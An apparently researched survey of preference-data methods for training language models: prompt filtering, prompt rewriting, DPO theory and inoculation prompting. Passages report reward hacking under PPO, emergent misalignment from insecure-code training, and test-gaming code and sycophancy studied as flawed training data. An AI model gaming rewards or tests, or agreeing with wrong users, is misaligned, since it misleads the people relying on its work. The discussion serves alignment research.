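The AlpacaEval 2 result alone would be weak evidence, because the model trained on the original prompts scored 11.90% in this experiment but 17.59% in another that Lee and colleagues describe as having the same settings. That difference is larger than the one between RIP and no filter. But RIP did worse than no filter on every measure they report, and on MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct it removed nearly all the benefit of training. A simpler filter based on reward also did badly, scoring 9.00% on AlpacaEval 2, so the cause is probably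 something about filtering in this setting rather than a mistake in applying RIP.

The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Yu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts before filtering | 20,000 from WildChat | 32,000 from UltraFeedback |
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, trained only on example answers |
| Responses per prompt | 64 | 2 |
| Length of training | Until scores on separate prompts stopped improving | Three passes over the data |
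| DPO's $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The source of the prompts may matter most. WildChat contains a lot of junk, so even a crude filter can do some good. UltraFeedback's prompts come from established collections, so a filter as strict as RIP would discard mostly usable ones. Many of its FLAN prompts call for an answer of only a few words, and a length cutoff would remove almost all such tasks.

The meaning of the reward gap depends on the number of responses. If a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 responses are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with about 1.1 for two responses. A small gap between the best and worst of 64 suggests that the model answers the prompt consistently, but two responses may be similar by chance. With only two responses, keeping pairs with small gaps therefore favours near-ties, whose labels are little better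 than random.

Yu and colleagues' own tests support this. On separate validation prompts, RIP improved the ArmoRM score by 0.0067 with 64 responses per prompt, but by only 0.0039 with 8. Filtering also worked in their HelpSteer2 experiment, which had only two responses per prompt, but that filter used neither the gap nor the reward.

The starting model could matter too. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on preferences, so it may have needed only a few thousand more good examples. A model trained only on example answers had more to learn, so losing prompts probably hurt it more. An experiment that changed one row of the table at a time, starting with the prompts, could separate these explanations.

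### Keeping hard prompts or dropping them

RIP drops prompts whose responses score badly, while a filter from ByteDance keeps them. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million prompts to a training set of one million. They trained a model on the full set with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, and found that the extra prompts brought no improvement.

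To find out why, they looked at the scores. Their reward model compares the policy's response with a reference and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. For other tasks, it is the best of several responses from the model before reinforcement learning. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should have meant that the policy's responses were better than the references.

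The researchers read the responses and found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns that raised its score without doing the task better, a problem known as reward hacking. The hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

The Pre-PPO filter keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, or about half a million. It first adjusts scores within each subject area so that areas with generally low scores don't dominate the selection. A model of about 150 billion parameters scored 35.1 on the company's harder test set with these prompts added to the original million, and 34.0 with the original prompts alone. The gains were largest in science and maths and on unfamiliar kinds of task, while instruction following fell by 0.4 points. A smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, kept improving with Pre-PPO after the usual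 training had levelled off. Adding the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts worked less well than adding 10%. A comparison with a random 10% of the new prompts would show more directly how much selecting by score contributed.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied self-play in which a policy generates five responses to each prompt and a reward model picks the best and worst for DPO. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses, where a lower average means a harder prompt. They trained some models on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback and others on an equal number of prompts drawn at random from the rest. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the results for easier prompts averaged over three runs.

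| Starting model | Before training | Hard prompts | Easier prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tülu 3 8B, trained only on example answers | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still improved every model, but by less than easier ones did. Adding them to the easier ones slightly reduced the scores of Tülu and Mistral. Removing the hardest 30% raised Tülu's win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, whereas removing a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. Removing the hardest half raised Mistral's win rate from 29.2% to 31.0%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared different removal rates on the same benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and reported the best ones. On Arena-Hard, the gains over the full set were only about half a point.

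Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts useful for training. Picking the chosen response from 20 attempts instead of five did not help, and neither did taking it from a 70B model or training on easy prompts first. They conclude that the limit is the model's ability, not the quality of the chosen responses.

### Whether the two results conflict

Pre-PPO and the self-play filter differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

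| | Pre-PPO | Self-play filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a hard prompt | Response compares badly with a reference for the same prompt | Ten responses have a low average reward |
| What the filter does | Adds the hardest 10% of new prompts to an existing set | Removes the hardest 30% or 50% |
| Algorithm | PPO, with new responses throughout training | DPO, on pairs made beforehand |
| Model size | About 25 and 150 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion parameters |

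The same prompt can be harder by one definition of difficulty than by another. Responses to "alignment in excel vb.net" may all get low rewards because nobody can tell what the person wants, so the prompt is hard by Xiao and colleagues' definition. But the reference response has the same problem, so the policy may match it and get a Pre-PPO score of about 0.5, which puts the prompt among the harder ones but probably not in the lowest tenth. A difficult geometry problem that the policy gets wrong is hard by both definitions. A low Pre-PPO score means that a better response exists, whereas a low average reward could also mean that no good response is possible.

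Another weakness of average rewards is that the pairwise loss doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Comparing each response with a reference for the same prompt reduces this problem. RIP's reward gap avoids it completely, although it was the least useful of RIP's three measures.

Which prompts are risky depends on the training algorithm. During PPO, the policy keeps producing new responses, so over thousands of steps it can learn to produce ones that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Shen and colleagues found this happening on prompts with high scores. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the policy less opportunity to do this, so high-scoring prompts are less of a risk. Model size probably matters too, because the disadvantage of hard prompts almost disappeared with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the most capable of the three models that Xiao and colleagues tested.

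The results are therefore compatible, and a developer could drop both the prompts that get only bad responses and those on which the policy already seems to beat its reference. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rule. It keeps a prompt only if a reward model scores GPT-4's response higher than the response from the team's own model by more than a set margin. A meaningless prompt should fail because both responses score badly, and an easy one because both score well. The rule removed about 10% of the prompts, but its effect is unknown because the paper's experiments compare only later stages of the pipeline.

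The results of Xiao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the other DPO experiments. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found almost no difference between hard and easier prompts, yet RIP improved the same model by 9.4 points, possibly because even UltraFeedback's hard prompts are real tasks, while many of WildChat's worst prompts are not requests. RIP also uses the worst response instead of the average. When Yu and colleagues filtered WildChat by average reward alone, the ArmoRM score on their validation prompts improved less than half as much as when they filtered by the reward of the rejected response.

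Lee and colleagues found that filtering by reward hurt an 8B model trained on UltraFeedback, while Xiao and colleagues found that it helped a similar model. The amount removed may explain the difference. Tülu's win rate peaked when the researchers dropped 30% of the prompts and declined when they dropped more, whereas RIP's cutoffs removed 77% of WildChat. A developer with a fairly clean set of prompts should probably start by removing a much smaller share than RIP did, and test the result on short and vague requests as well as on the usual benchmarks.

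## Rewriting prompts before responses are generated and rated

Filtering shrinks the dataset and can do more harm than good when the prompts are already fairly clean. Lee and colleagues instead keep every prompt and have a language model rewrite the weak ones. The policy then responds to the new wording, and those responses become the preference pair. In most of their tests, this works better than training on the original prompts. But all of the tests use tidy benchmark prompts, so they provide little evidence of how the trained model handles messages as people type them.

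### The ceiling and the floor

The idea of rewriting prompts came from the comparison described earlier, in which both the best and the worst responses to low-graded prompts scored lower than those to high-graded prompts. Lee and colleagues use the best of $N$ responses to estimate the best the policy can do with a prompt (its ceiling) and the worst of $N$ to estimate its floor. Even with 16 responses, high-graded prompts had a substantially higher ceiling than low-graded ones, so extra sampling did not make up for a bad prompt.

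Preference pairs come out of this range. Let $F_x(t)$ be the probability that a response to prompt $x$ scores at most $t$. With $K$ responses, the chance that at least one beats a high mark $t_h$ is

$$1 - F_x(t_h)^K$$

Suppose one in five responses to "make this better, its for my boss" is good. With two responses, the chance of having a good one to choose is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%. If a clearer prompt doubled the share of good responses, the chance would rise to 64%. The chance that a pair includes a useless response depends on the share of useless responses in the same way.

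The grades alone don't prove that wording is the cause, because prompts with low grades may also be about harder subjects. A second test, which compared scores for the same set of prompts before and after rewriting, is more convincing. The best and worst scores both rose, and they rose most for prompts with low grades. But the reward model scored the new responses against the new prompts, and scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, so some of the rise may come from the change in prompt rather than from better responses.

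### How much each pair contributes to DPO

A higher ceiling gives the policy better responses to learn from. The argument for a higher floor rests on the factor $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ from the previous section, which shrinks as the policy learns to tell the two responses apart. It appears when one differentiates the DPO loss on a single pair:

$$-\beta \, \sigma(-\Delta_\theta) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right]$$

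Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the bracket makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor sets the size of the step. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

For the email request, the gap would stay small for longer if the rejected response were merely too formal than if it were an empty apology, so the policy would keep learning from the pair.

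$\beta$ determines how soon the factor shrinks. The table shows the factor after training has raised $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)$ by a given amount.

| Rise in the log ratio | Factor with β = 0.1 | Factor with β = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 300 | under 0.001 | 0.05 |

Lee and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.01$. At that setting, a pair keeps most of its influence until the log ratio has risen by about 100, which is a large change even for a response of several hundred tokens. They don't report how the gaps developed during training. They also acknowledge that the argument depends on a large gap in the reward model's scores becoming a large gap in the policy's implied scores.

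There is a more direct reason to doubt that the floor matters much. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, held the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, and performance hardly changed. When they held the rejected responses fixed and improved the chosen ones, performance rose consistently. Their theory points the same way. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and each is drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

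$$\left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses taken from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO imitates the chosen responses. Changing $\pi_l$ where chosen responses are rare barely changes the result.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rated responses from 0 to 9 and got the best results from high-scoring pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points. This could be because better rejected responses help, but the chosen responses in these pairs are also good, so the result fits Pan and colleagues' findings as well. If rewriting prompts helps, it probably does so mainly by improving the chosen responses.

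### The rewriting loop

Lee and colleagues took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and put each through the following loop:

1. The policy generates two responses, and ArmoRM scores them.
2. If the lower score is at least 0.13, the prompt needs no more work.
3. If it is below 0.13, GPT-4o grades the prompt from 1 to 5 on seven rubrics and adds a short note to each grade. The rubrics are clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format.
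4. GPT-4o reads the prompt and the notes and writes a new version.
5. The policy responds to the new version, and the check starts again. Each prompt gets at most three rewrites.

The higher-scoring response then becomes the chosen one, and the dataset stores it with the latest version of the prompt. Sampling, rating and training therefore all use the rewritten text, which keeps the preference valid for the prompt it is stored with. But the dataset omits the original prompt, so the policy never trains on it. A developer could also store the original with the new responses, but that creates other problems.

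One round of feedback and rewriting costs about $0.0026 per prompt, so three rounds for all 32,000 would cost about $250.

A response can score badly because the policy is bad at the task, even when the prompt is fine. To check the loop's choice of prompts to rewrite, three people looked at each of 30 prompts with its responses and judged whether the prompt needed rewriting. Their majority verdict matched the loop's for 76.7% of the prompts. The loop had picked half of the prompts for rewriting, so guessing would have matched about half the time. The judges had instructions to look for a fault in the prompt when a response scored badly, which probably raised the agreement.

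### How many prompts were rewritten

Lee and colleagues describe the 0.13 threshold inconsistently, saying in one place that it marks roughly the top 30% of reward scores and in another that it leads to rewriting about 30% of the prompts.

If only 30% of responses score above 0.13, at most 30% of prompts can have two such responses. The loop would then rewrite at least 70% of the prompts, and about 91% if the two scores were independent.

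An average in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Before rewriting, the lower of the two scores averaged 0.100. If 70% of prompts had already reached 0.13, the other 30% would have averaged 0.03 or less, which is implausible because even the worst of 16 responses to low-graded prompts averaged 0.063. If the appendix average covers the whole dataset, the loop rewrote most of the prompts, including many that were clear but difficult.

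After rewriting, the average was 0.114, still below the threshold. Many prompts must therefore have used up their three rewrites without passing. The loop still keeps the last version of each such prompt, even if the original had led to better responses.

### Gains in five settings

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on original and rewritten prompts. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The first two rows are from the main experiment, and the others are from tests of whether the result depends on GPT-4o or ArmoRM.

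| Setting | DPO, original | DPO, rewritten | SimPO, original | SimPO, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.90% | 18.78% | 15.90% | 20.30% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.95% | 14.60% | 16.83% | 17.40% |
| Llama 3 8B, with a small Llama model as the rewriter | 17.59% | 19.00% | 14.92% | 17.07% |
| Llama 3 8B, with an OpenAssistant reward model throughout | 16.56% | 17.20% | 8.07% | 13.84% |
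| Llama 3 8B, with ArmoRM picking prompts and an OpenAssistant model labelling pairs | 11.71% | 13.86% | 12.32% | 13.31% |

Rewriting helped in all ten comparisons, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. The size of the gain is much less certain. The largest gain was 6.9 points, for Llama with DPO, while the median was about 1.9. That largest gain is also measured against the lower of the two baselines compared earlier. Measured against the higher one, the 17.59% from original prompts in the test with the small rewriter, the same 18.78% result would be a gain of about 1.2 points.

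Results on the other tests are less consistent. In the main experiment, win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose on both MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct for every combination of model and algorithm, but average grades on the same two tests fell slightly for Mistral with DPO. With the small rewriter, the Evol-Instruct win rate for Llama with DPO fell from 40.6% to 36.0%.

Lee and colleagues also tried DPO on a medical preference dataset. Accuracy rose by less than a point on two sets of medical questions, and from 19.6% to 25.4% on a third, PubMedQA. Both PubMedQA scores are below the 33% expected from random guessing, since each question has only three possible answers. The models may have failed to answer in the expected form, in which case the gain shows little about medical knowledge.

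### What the rubrics add

Rewriting by GPT-4o might help even without the rubrics. The next table compares several ways of altering the data for Llama 3 8B with DPO, again by length-controlled win rate.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Original prompts | 11.90% |
| Prompts modified to encourage step-by-step reasoning | 9.42% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 9.75% |
| Original prompts with revised responses | 11.81% |
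| All prompts rewritten once by GPT-4o, without rubric feedback | 16.23% |
| All prompts rewritten once by GPT-4o, with rubric feedback | 19.54% |
| The full loop, with the threshold and up to three rewrites | 18.78% |

Paraphrasing the prompts did worse than leaving them unchanged, so new wording alone isn't enough. GPT-4o's rewrites without rubric feedback produced more than half of the gain from its rewrites with feedback. In that test, GPT-4o still had the same general guidance on what a good prompt looks like, but no diagnosis of each prompt. The two versions tied on MT-Bench, while on Evol-Instruct the feedback raised the win rate from 36.2% to 41.7%.

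The last two rows suggest that the threshold contributes little. Rewriting every prompt once did at least as well on AlpacaEval 2 as rewriting only weak prompts up to three times, and it did better on Evol-Instruct. Because a single rewrite involves no repeated attempts, this result also addresses the possible objection that the loop's improvement may come from resampling responses to prompts that first got bad ones.

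When Lee and colleagues raised the threshold so that the loop rewrote more prompts, SimPO's results declined but DPO's did not. They suspect that the responses became less varied, which left weaker differences to learn from. A rewriting rate that works for one algorithm may therefore not work for another.

The rubrics may also not measure what makes a prompt useful. Lee and colleagues correlated increases in each grade with increases in the responses' rewards. The strongest correlation, for safety, was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The correlations were close to zero for specificity and completeness, the two rubrics that come closest to describing an underspecified prompt, so these results give no evidence that adding missing details raised the rewards.

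### Rewriting during several rounds of training

In online preference learning, the policy generates new responses in each round and trains on them before the next round. To test whether a policy that keeps improving could handle weak prompts by itself, Lee and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B on the 3.3% of the data that already had labels, then ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. They rewrote every prompt once before each round.

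The table shows changes in percentage points after the third round for three ways of labelling the new pairs. SPA and the second method both use scores implied by the policy's own probabilities, but SPA also softens labels when the gap between the two scores is small.

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench win rate | Evol-Instruct win rate |
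|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SPA | +0.3 | +0.7 | +5.3 | 0.0 |
| The policy's implied scores | +0.4 | +7.1 | +2.5 | +5.3 |
| A separate reward model | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −2.7 |

The length-controlled gains are all under one point. In the second row, the uncorrected win rate rose by 7.1 points but the length-controlled one by only 0.4, so most of that gain probably came from longer responses. Rewriting seems to help less here than in the main experiment, although the different labels and schedule prevent a direct comparison.

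Some of the losses were on tasks with a strict output format. In one example, the prompt asked for the people, organizations and places in a news article as a JSON dictionary. The model trained on original prompts returned only the dictionary and scored 9 out of 10. The model trained on rewritten prompts first wrote a list that included "sustainable future" and "skilled workforce", then counted a planned factory as a place, and scored 5. This is a single case, and nobody has explained how clearer training prompts would cause the worse response.

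### Whether the rewrites kept the task

A rewrite can make a prompt easier to answer by changing what it asks. Lee and colleagues showed people 60 prompts alongside their rewrites and asked whether the task was still the same:

| Verdict | Prompts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same intent | 40 | 66.7% |
| Minor shift: same core task, but different constraints or format | 13 | 21.7% |
| Major shift: a different task or aim | 5 | 8.3% |
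| No majority | 2 | 3.3% |

The 88.4% reported as preserving the core task combines the first two rows. With a sample of only 60 prompts, the true share of major shifts could plausibly be from 4% to 18%. If the share is 8.3% and the loop rewrote 70% of the 32,000 prompts, about 1,900 of them would now be for a different task.

Minor shifts matter too, because resolving an ambiguity usually counts as one. In the published example, GPT-4o changed "Create a sentence using five synonyms" to ask for five synonyms for "happy". It had to pick a word, and this choice does no harm. But turning "make this better, its for my boss" into a request for a formal email would probably also count as a minor shift, or even as the same intent, although the original left open whether the author wanted a formal rewrite or a light correction. People comparing the two prompts can't tell which one the author wanted.

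GPT-4o has to make such guesses because its instructions are to preserve the intent while resolving any ambiguity, and to produce one instruction that a model can carry out directly. It therefore rewrites prompts that should get a clarifying question into ones that don't need one. The policy can't learn to ask clarifying questions from such data, however accurate the ratings are.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the rewrites had made the tasks easier, using a difficulty score that compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without the prompt. The average score rose from 0.64 to 0.68, which indicates slightly harder tasks. This is some evidence against a general drift towards easy tasks, but the average could have risen even if a few hundred prompts had lost their difficult part.

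### False premises

One of the major shifts turned the prompt "How to use corkscrew to chop the vegetables?" into instructions to hold a knife securely and chop carrots, onions and bell peppers on a stable board. Lee and colleagues attribute this change to the safety and answerability rubrics, and argue that such shifts can improve the data.

Another of their example prompts is "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" The policy's two original responses were 2 cm and 2.5 cm. The rewritten prompt is about needles that vets use on monkeys' ears, and the responses to it are more plausible. A good response to the original would have asked what needle the person meant, or said that monkeys' ears don't normally contain one.

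Both questions resemble those in FalseQA, one of the sources that Cui and colleagues used for UltraFeedback. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) created FalseQA because language models often accept a false premise even when they can correctly answer a direct question about that premise. For example, GPT-3 answered yes when asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, but no when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

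People wrote each false-premise question for FalseQA and then edited it as little as possible to make the premise true. For example, they paired "List a software that is developed by Edison" with the same request about Bill Gates. A model trained on both versions has to check the premise, because the wording is otherwise nearly identical. The rewriting loop can make the same kind of edit, but it keeps only the version with the true premise.

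Losing even a few hundred of these questions could matter, because Hu and colleagues found that 256 examples were enough for models with more than a billion parameters to distinguish true from false premises over 70% of the time. FalseQA's training set has 1,187 false-premise questions, so a random half of UltraFeedback should contain about 600.

But keeping the original questions would not be enough, because both original responses about the monkey accepted the premise, so that pair could not have trained the policy to reject it. FalseQA includes an explanation of what is wrong with each question. A developer could keep the prompt unchanged and use that explanation as the chosen response, with a policy response that accepts the premise as the rejected one.

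### Requests that call for refusal

The safety rubric could have a similar effect on dangerous requests. It lowers a prompt's grade if the prompt may draw a harmful response, and GPT-4o is then instructed to write a safe version. A request for help with a poisoning should get a refusal, preferably a thoughtful one, but it might be rewritten as a question about storing chemicals safely, which just needs an answer.

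This example is invented. The closest one in the appendices is the corkscrew question, and Lee and colleagues don't count how many dangerous requests the loop made harmless. Their correlations are slight evidence that it does this, because improvements in the safety grade correlated more strongly with higher rewards than improvements in any other grade. We would expect this if refusals score badly and ordinary answers to harmless questions score well.

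The effect on training would resemble that of RIP, which removed such prompts, but it would be harder to notice. The study doesn't test whether the trained models still refuse dangerous requests.

### Falling back on the original

A developer could check each rewrite and restore the original if the two differ too much. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks*, do this in a different setting, where they rewrite text that a model has to translate or summarize. They found that a general-purpose model used for rewriting often invented content or changed the meaning of longer texts. Their filter compares the wording of the two versions to decide whether to keep the rewrite.

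Such a filter would probably have rejected the rewritten corkscrew question, which shares few words with the original, and it would reject many useful rewrites for the same reason. It would accept a version that only replaced "corkscrew" with "knife", even though changing that one word in eight removes the false premise. A check that the task is unchanged would have to test whether the best response to the original would still be a good response to the rewrite.

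Lee and colleagues rewrite only the training prompts, whereas Zhou and colleagues also rewrite inputs when the model is in use. Training on clean prompts would match a model's use if the product cleaned up every message before the model saw it. Without that step, the model receives a different kind of prompt from those it was trained on.

### The missing test on raw prompts

Whether that mismatch is harmful is an open question. AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct all use selected or purpose-made prompts, which the rewritten training prompts may resemble more closely than the originals did. In the experiments with different prompt sources, models gained most on prompts like those they trained on. Part of the improvement could therefore come from matching the style of the tests.

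An experiment could test whether rewriting training prompts makes a model more helpful to real users by splitting WildChat prompts into training and test sets, with no user in both. One copy of the model would train on the original prompts and another on rewritten ones, with the same reward model and number of pairs. Both would then respond to the test prompts as users typed them and to rewritten versions. If the copy trained on rewritten prompts did better only on the rewritten test prompts, the gain would be a matter of style. If it also did better on the originals, rewriting would have made it a better assistant for the people who wrote them.

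The judges would need to see the raw prompt and, if possible, some account of what the user wanted, because a judge who saw only the rewrite would reward responses that fit the rewriter's guess. The results should include separate figures for vague requests, requests with false premises and dangerous requests. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have made this comparison.

Some evidence suggests that training on rewritten prompts would only slightly reduce average performance on raw ones. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on synthetic prompts instead of real ones, it kept 93% of the gain on a test of real prompts. The loss is likely to be larger on requests that call for a question, a correction or a refusal, because rewriting turns these into ordinary tasks.

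## Sampling under one prompt and training under another

Rewriting a query before it reaches the model changes the training signal because it changes which responses there are to rate. The developer then has to decide which version of the prompt to rate the responses against and which to store with them. Lee and colleagues used the rewritten version for generating, rating and storing responses. A developer whose product rewrites queries as they arrive has both versions and can use different ones for different steps.

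### Four ways to rate and store the same responses

Let $x$ be the original prompt and $x'$ the rewrite, and suppose the policy produces both responses under $x'$. There are four combinations of rating prompt and training prompt:

- Rate against $x'$, train on $x'$. The policy learns to respond to rewritten prompts. Its behaviour on $x$ changes only as far as the training generalizes.
- Rate against $x'$, train on $x$. The policy learns to do without the rewriter, by producing from $x$ what it used to produce from $x'$. It also learns the rewriter's misreadings, because the judge rewarded responses that fit them.
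- Rate against $x$, train on $x$. The policy again learns to do without the rewriter, but a response that follows a misreading now loses to one that doesn't, provided the pair contains one.
- Rate against $x$, train on $x'$. The policy learns to respond to $x'$ in whatever way suited the author of $x$. If the rewrite was wrong, this means departing from a clear instruction.

Suppose a user types "python list remove" because they have forgotten how Python's `remove()` method works. The rewriter turns this into a request for code that removes duplicates from a list, and the policy produces two responses to the rewritten prompt. Response A is a short function that returns the list without duplicates. Response B does the same with a clumsy loop that calls `remove()`, and explains what that method does. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented.

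| | Rated against the original | Rated against the rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|
| Response A, short function | 2 | 9 |
| Response B, loop with `remove()` explained | 6 | 5 |

The two responses are the same throughout, but the lesson differs in each combination:

| Rating prompt | Training prompt | Chosen | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | Rewrite | A | Give short code to people who ask for duplicates to be removed |
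| Rewrite | Original | A | Remove duplicates for people who type "python list remove" |
| Original | Original | B | Explain `remove()` to people who type "python list remove" |
| Original | Rewrite | B | Give a clumsy loop to people who ask for duplicates to be removed |

Rating and training on the original prompt works best for this user, although B is still a poor answer. A plain explanation of `remove()` might have scored 10, but the policy was unlikely to write one when the rewritten prompt was about duplicates. Rating against the original prompt can reject a misreading, but it can't add a response that the rewrite kept the policy from sampling.

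Agreement between labellers won't reveal the problem either. Nearly all labellers who see only the rewrite will choose A, because the request is clear, while those who see "python list remove" may disagree about what it means. A developer who judges data by agreement would therefore prefer the ratings that contain the error.

### Why training on the original is off-policy

Training is on-policy if the policy wrote the responses under the same prompt it is trained on. Responses sampled under $x'$ and stored with $x$ are off-policy, even though the same model wrote them, because it would have written different ones for $x$.

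In reinforcement learning this causes a bias. The algorithm estimates how to raise the average reward of the responses that the policy gives to $x$, so it needs a sample of those responses. With responses to $x'$ instead, it has to reweight each one:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x')} \left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x')} \, r(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

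The fraction is the response's probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the rewrite. Suppose the policy writes a function like A in 5% of responses to the original prompt, "python list remove", and in 90% of responses to the rewrite. Each such function should count for 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06. If the policy explains `remove()` in 60% of responses to the original but only 1% of responses to the rewrite, each explanation should count for 60.

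Training without the weights concentrates on a response that the policy seldom gives to the original prompt, but using them makes the estimate depend on a few rare samples. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 responses to the rewritten prompt is an explanation, in which case the estimate would omit the most common response to the original prompt.

DPO needs no such weights, because its loss is defined for any pair of responses, whatever their source. However, training on the original prompt with B chosen over A makes B more probable relative to A, when the policy would seldom have generated either response to that prompt, so the pair may do little to improve its usual explanations of `remove()`.

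### Context distillation

Training can also be intended to make a model respond to one prompt as it would to another. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues used a long prompt to make a language model behave like a helpful assistant. The prompt contained fourteen example conversations, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). Including it with every request took extra computation and used up part of the limited text the model could read at once. Training directly on the fourteen conversations risked overfitting, so the researchers instead trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had with it. They called this context distillation.

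*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss in a form that matches the notation here:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CD}} = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} \left[ \pi_0(y \mid c, x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] \right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt to be absorbed, $\pi_0$ is the original model, which is given $c$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, which isn't.

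Bai and colleagues used the method to prepare the model that answered their first labellers. They put the long prompt in front of existing text, half of it from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran a 52-billion-parameter model on the combined text and recorded its 50 most probable next tokens, with their probabilities, at each position after the prompt. They then removed the prompt and trained models of every size to match those probabilities.

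In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell and colleagues sampled new responses, which is closer to the case of a rewritten query. The model worked through the steps of a task under a detailed prompt and then answered it. They trained the same model to give only the final answer, without the steps, under a much shorter prompt.

In the notation above, the detailed prompt is $x'$, the short one is $x$, and the developer trains on $x$. There is no judge, so the model learns whatever behavior the context produced, including mistakes. If a rewriter replaced the fixed context, the model would learn to treat "python list remove" as a question about duplicates.

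Newer versions use on-policy distillation to avoid the off-policy problem. The model under training writes the responses without the context, and a teacher that sees the context assesses them token by token. *Flux-OPD* (2026) applies this method to medical questions, among other tasks, with a context that changes during training.

### Changing only the training prompt

Context distillation removes text from the training prompt so that a behaviour no longer depends on that text. Two papers from October 2025 instead add text that asks for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to produce it only when asked. Both papers call this inoculation prompting. They leave the responses unchanged, so any difference in the trained models comes from the training prompt.

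Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had a model rewrite correct solutions to school maths problems in capitalized Spanish, then trained GPT-4.1 on them. The trained model answered unrelated requests in capitalized Spanish too. In another run, they added the system prompt (background instructions that precede the user's message) "You always speak in Spanish." to every training example and removed it for testing. That model answered in English, often still in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

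The prompt can also separate examples within a dataset. Ordinary training on solutions that were half in Spanish and half in French produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code without a warning, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A model trained with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and tested without it misbehaved far less on unrelated subjects, although it still wrote insecure code. A placebo prompt about writing code, worded much like an effective prompt but with no mention of the fault, did not help.

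In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put the instruction in the user's message instead and tried this on four kinds of flawed data. They tested each model without the instruction.

| Behaviour in the training responses | Instruction added in training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code written to pass only the visible test | Write code that works only on that test | More correct solutions and less cheating |
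| Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Score reviews in the ambiance category higher | Best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreement with users whose maths answers are always right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | Write a mean reply | Less harassment with four of five wordings |

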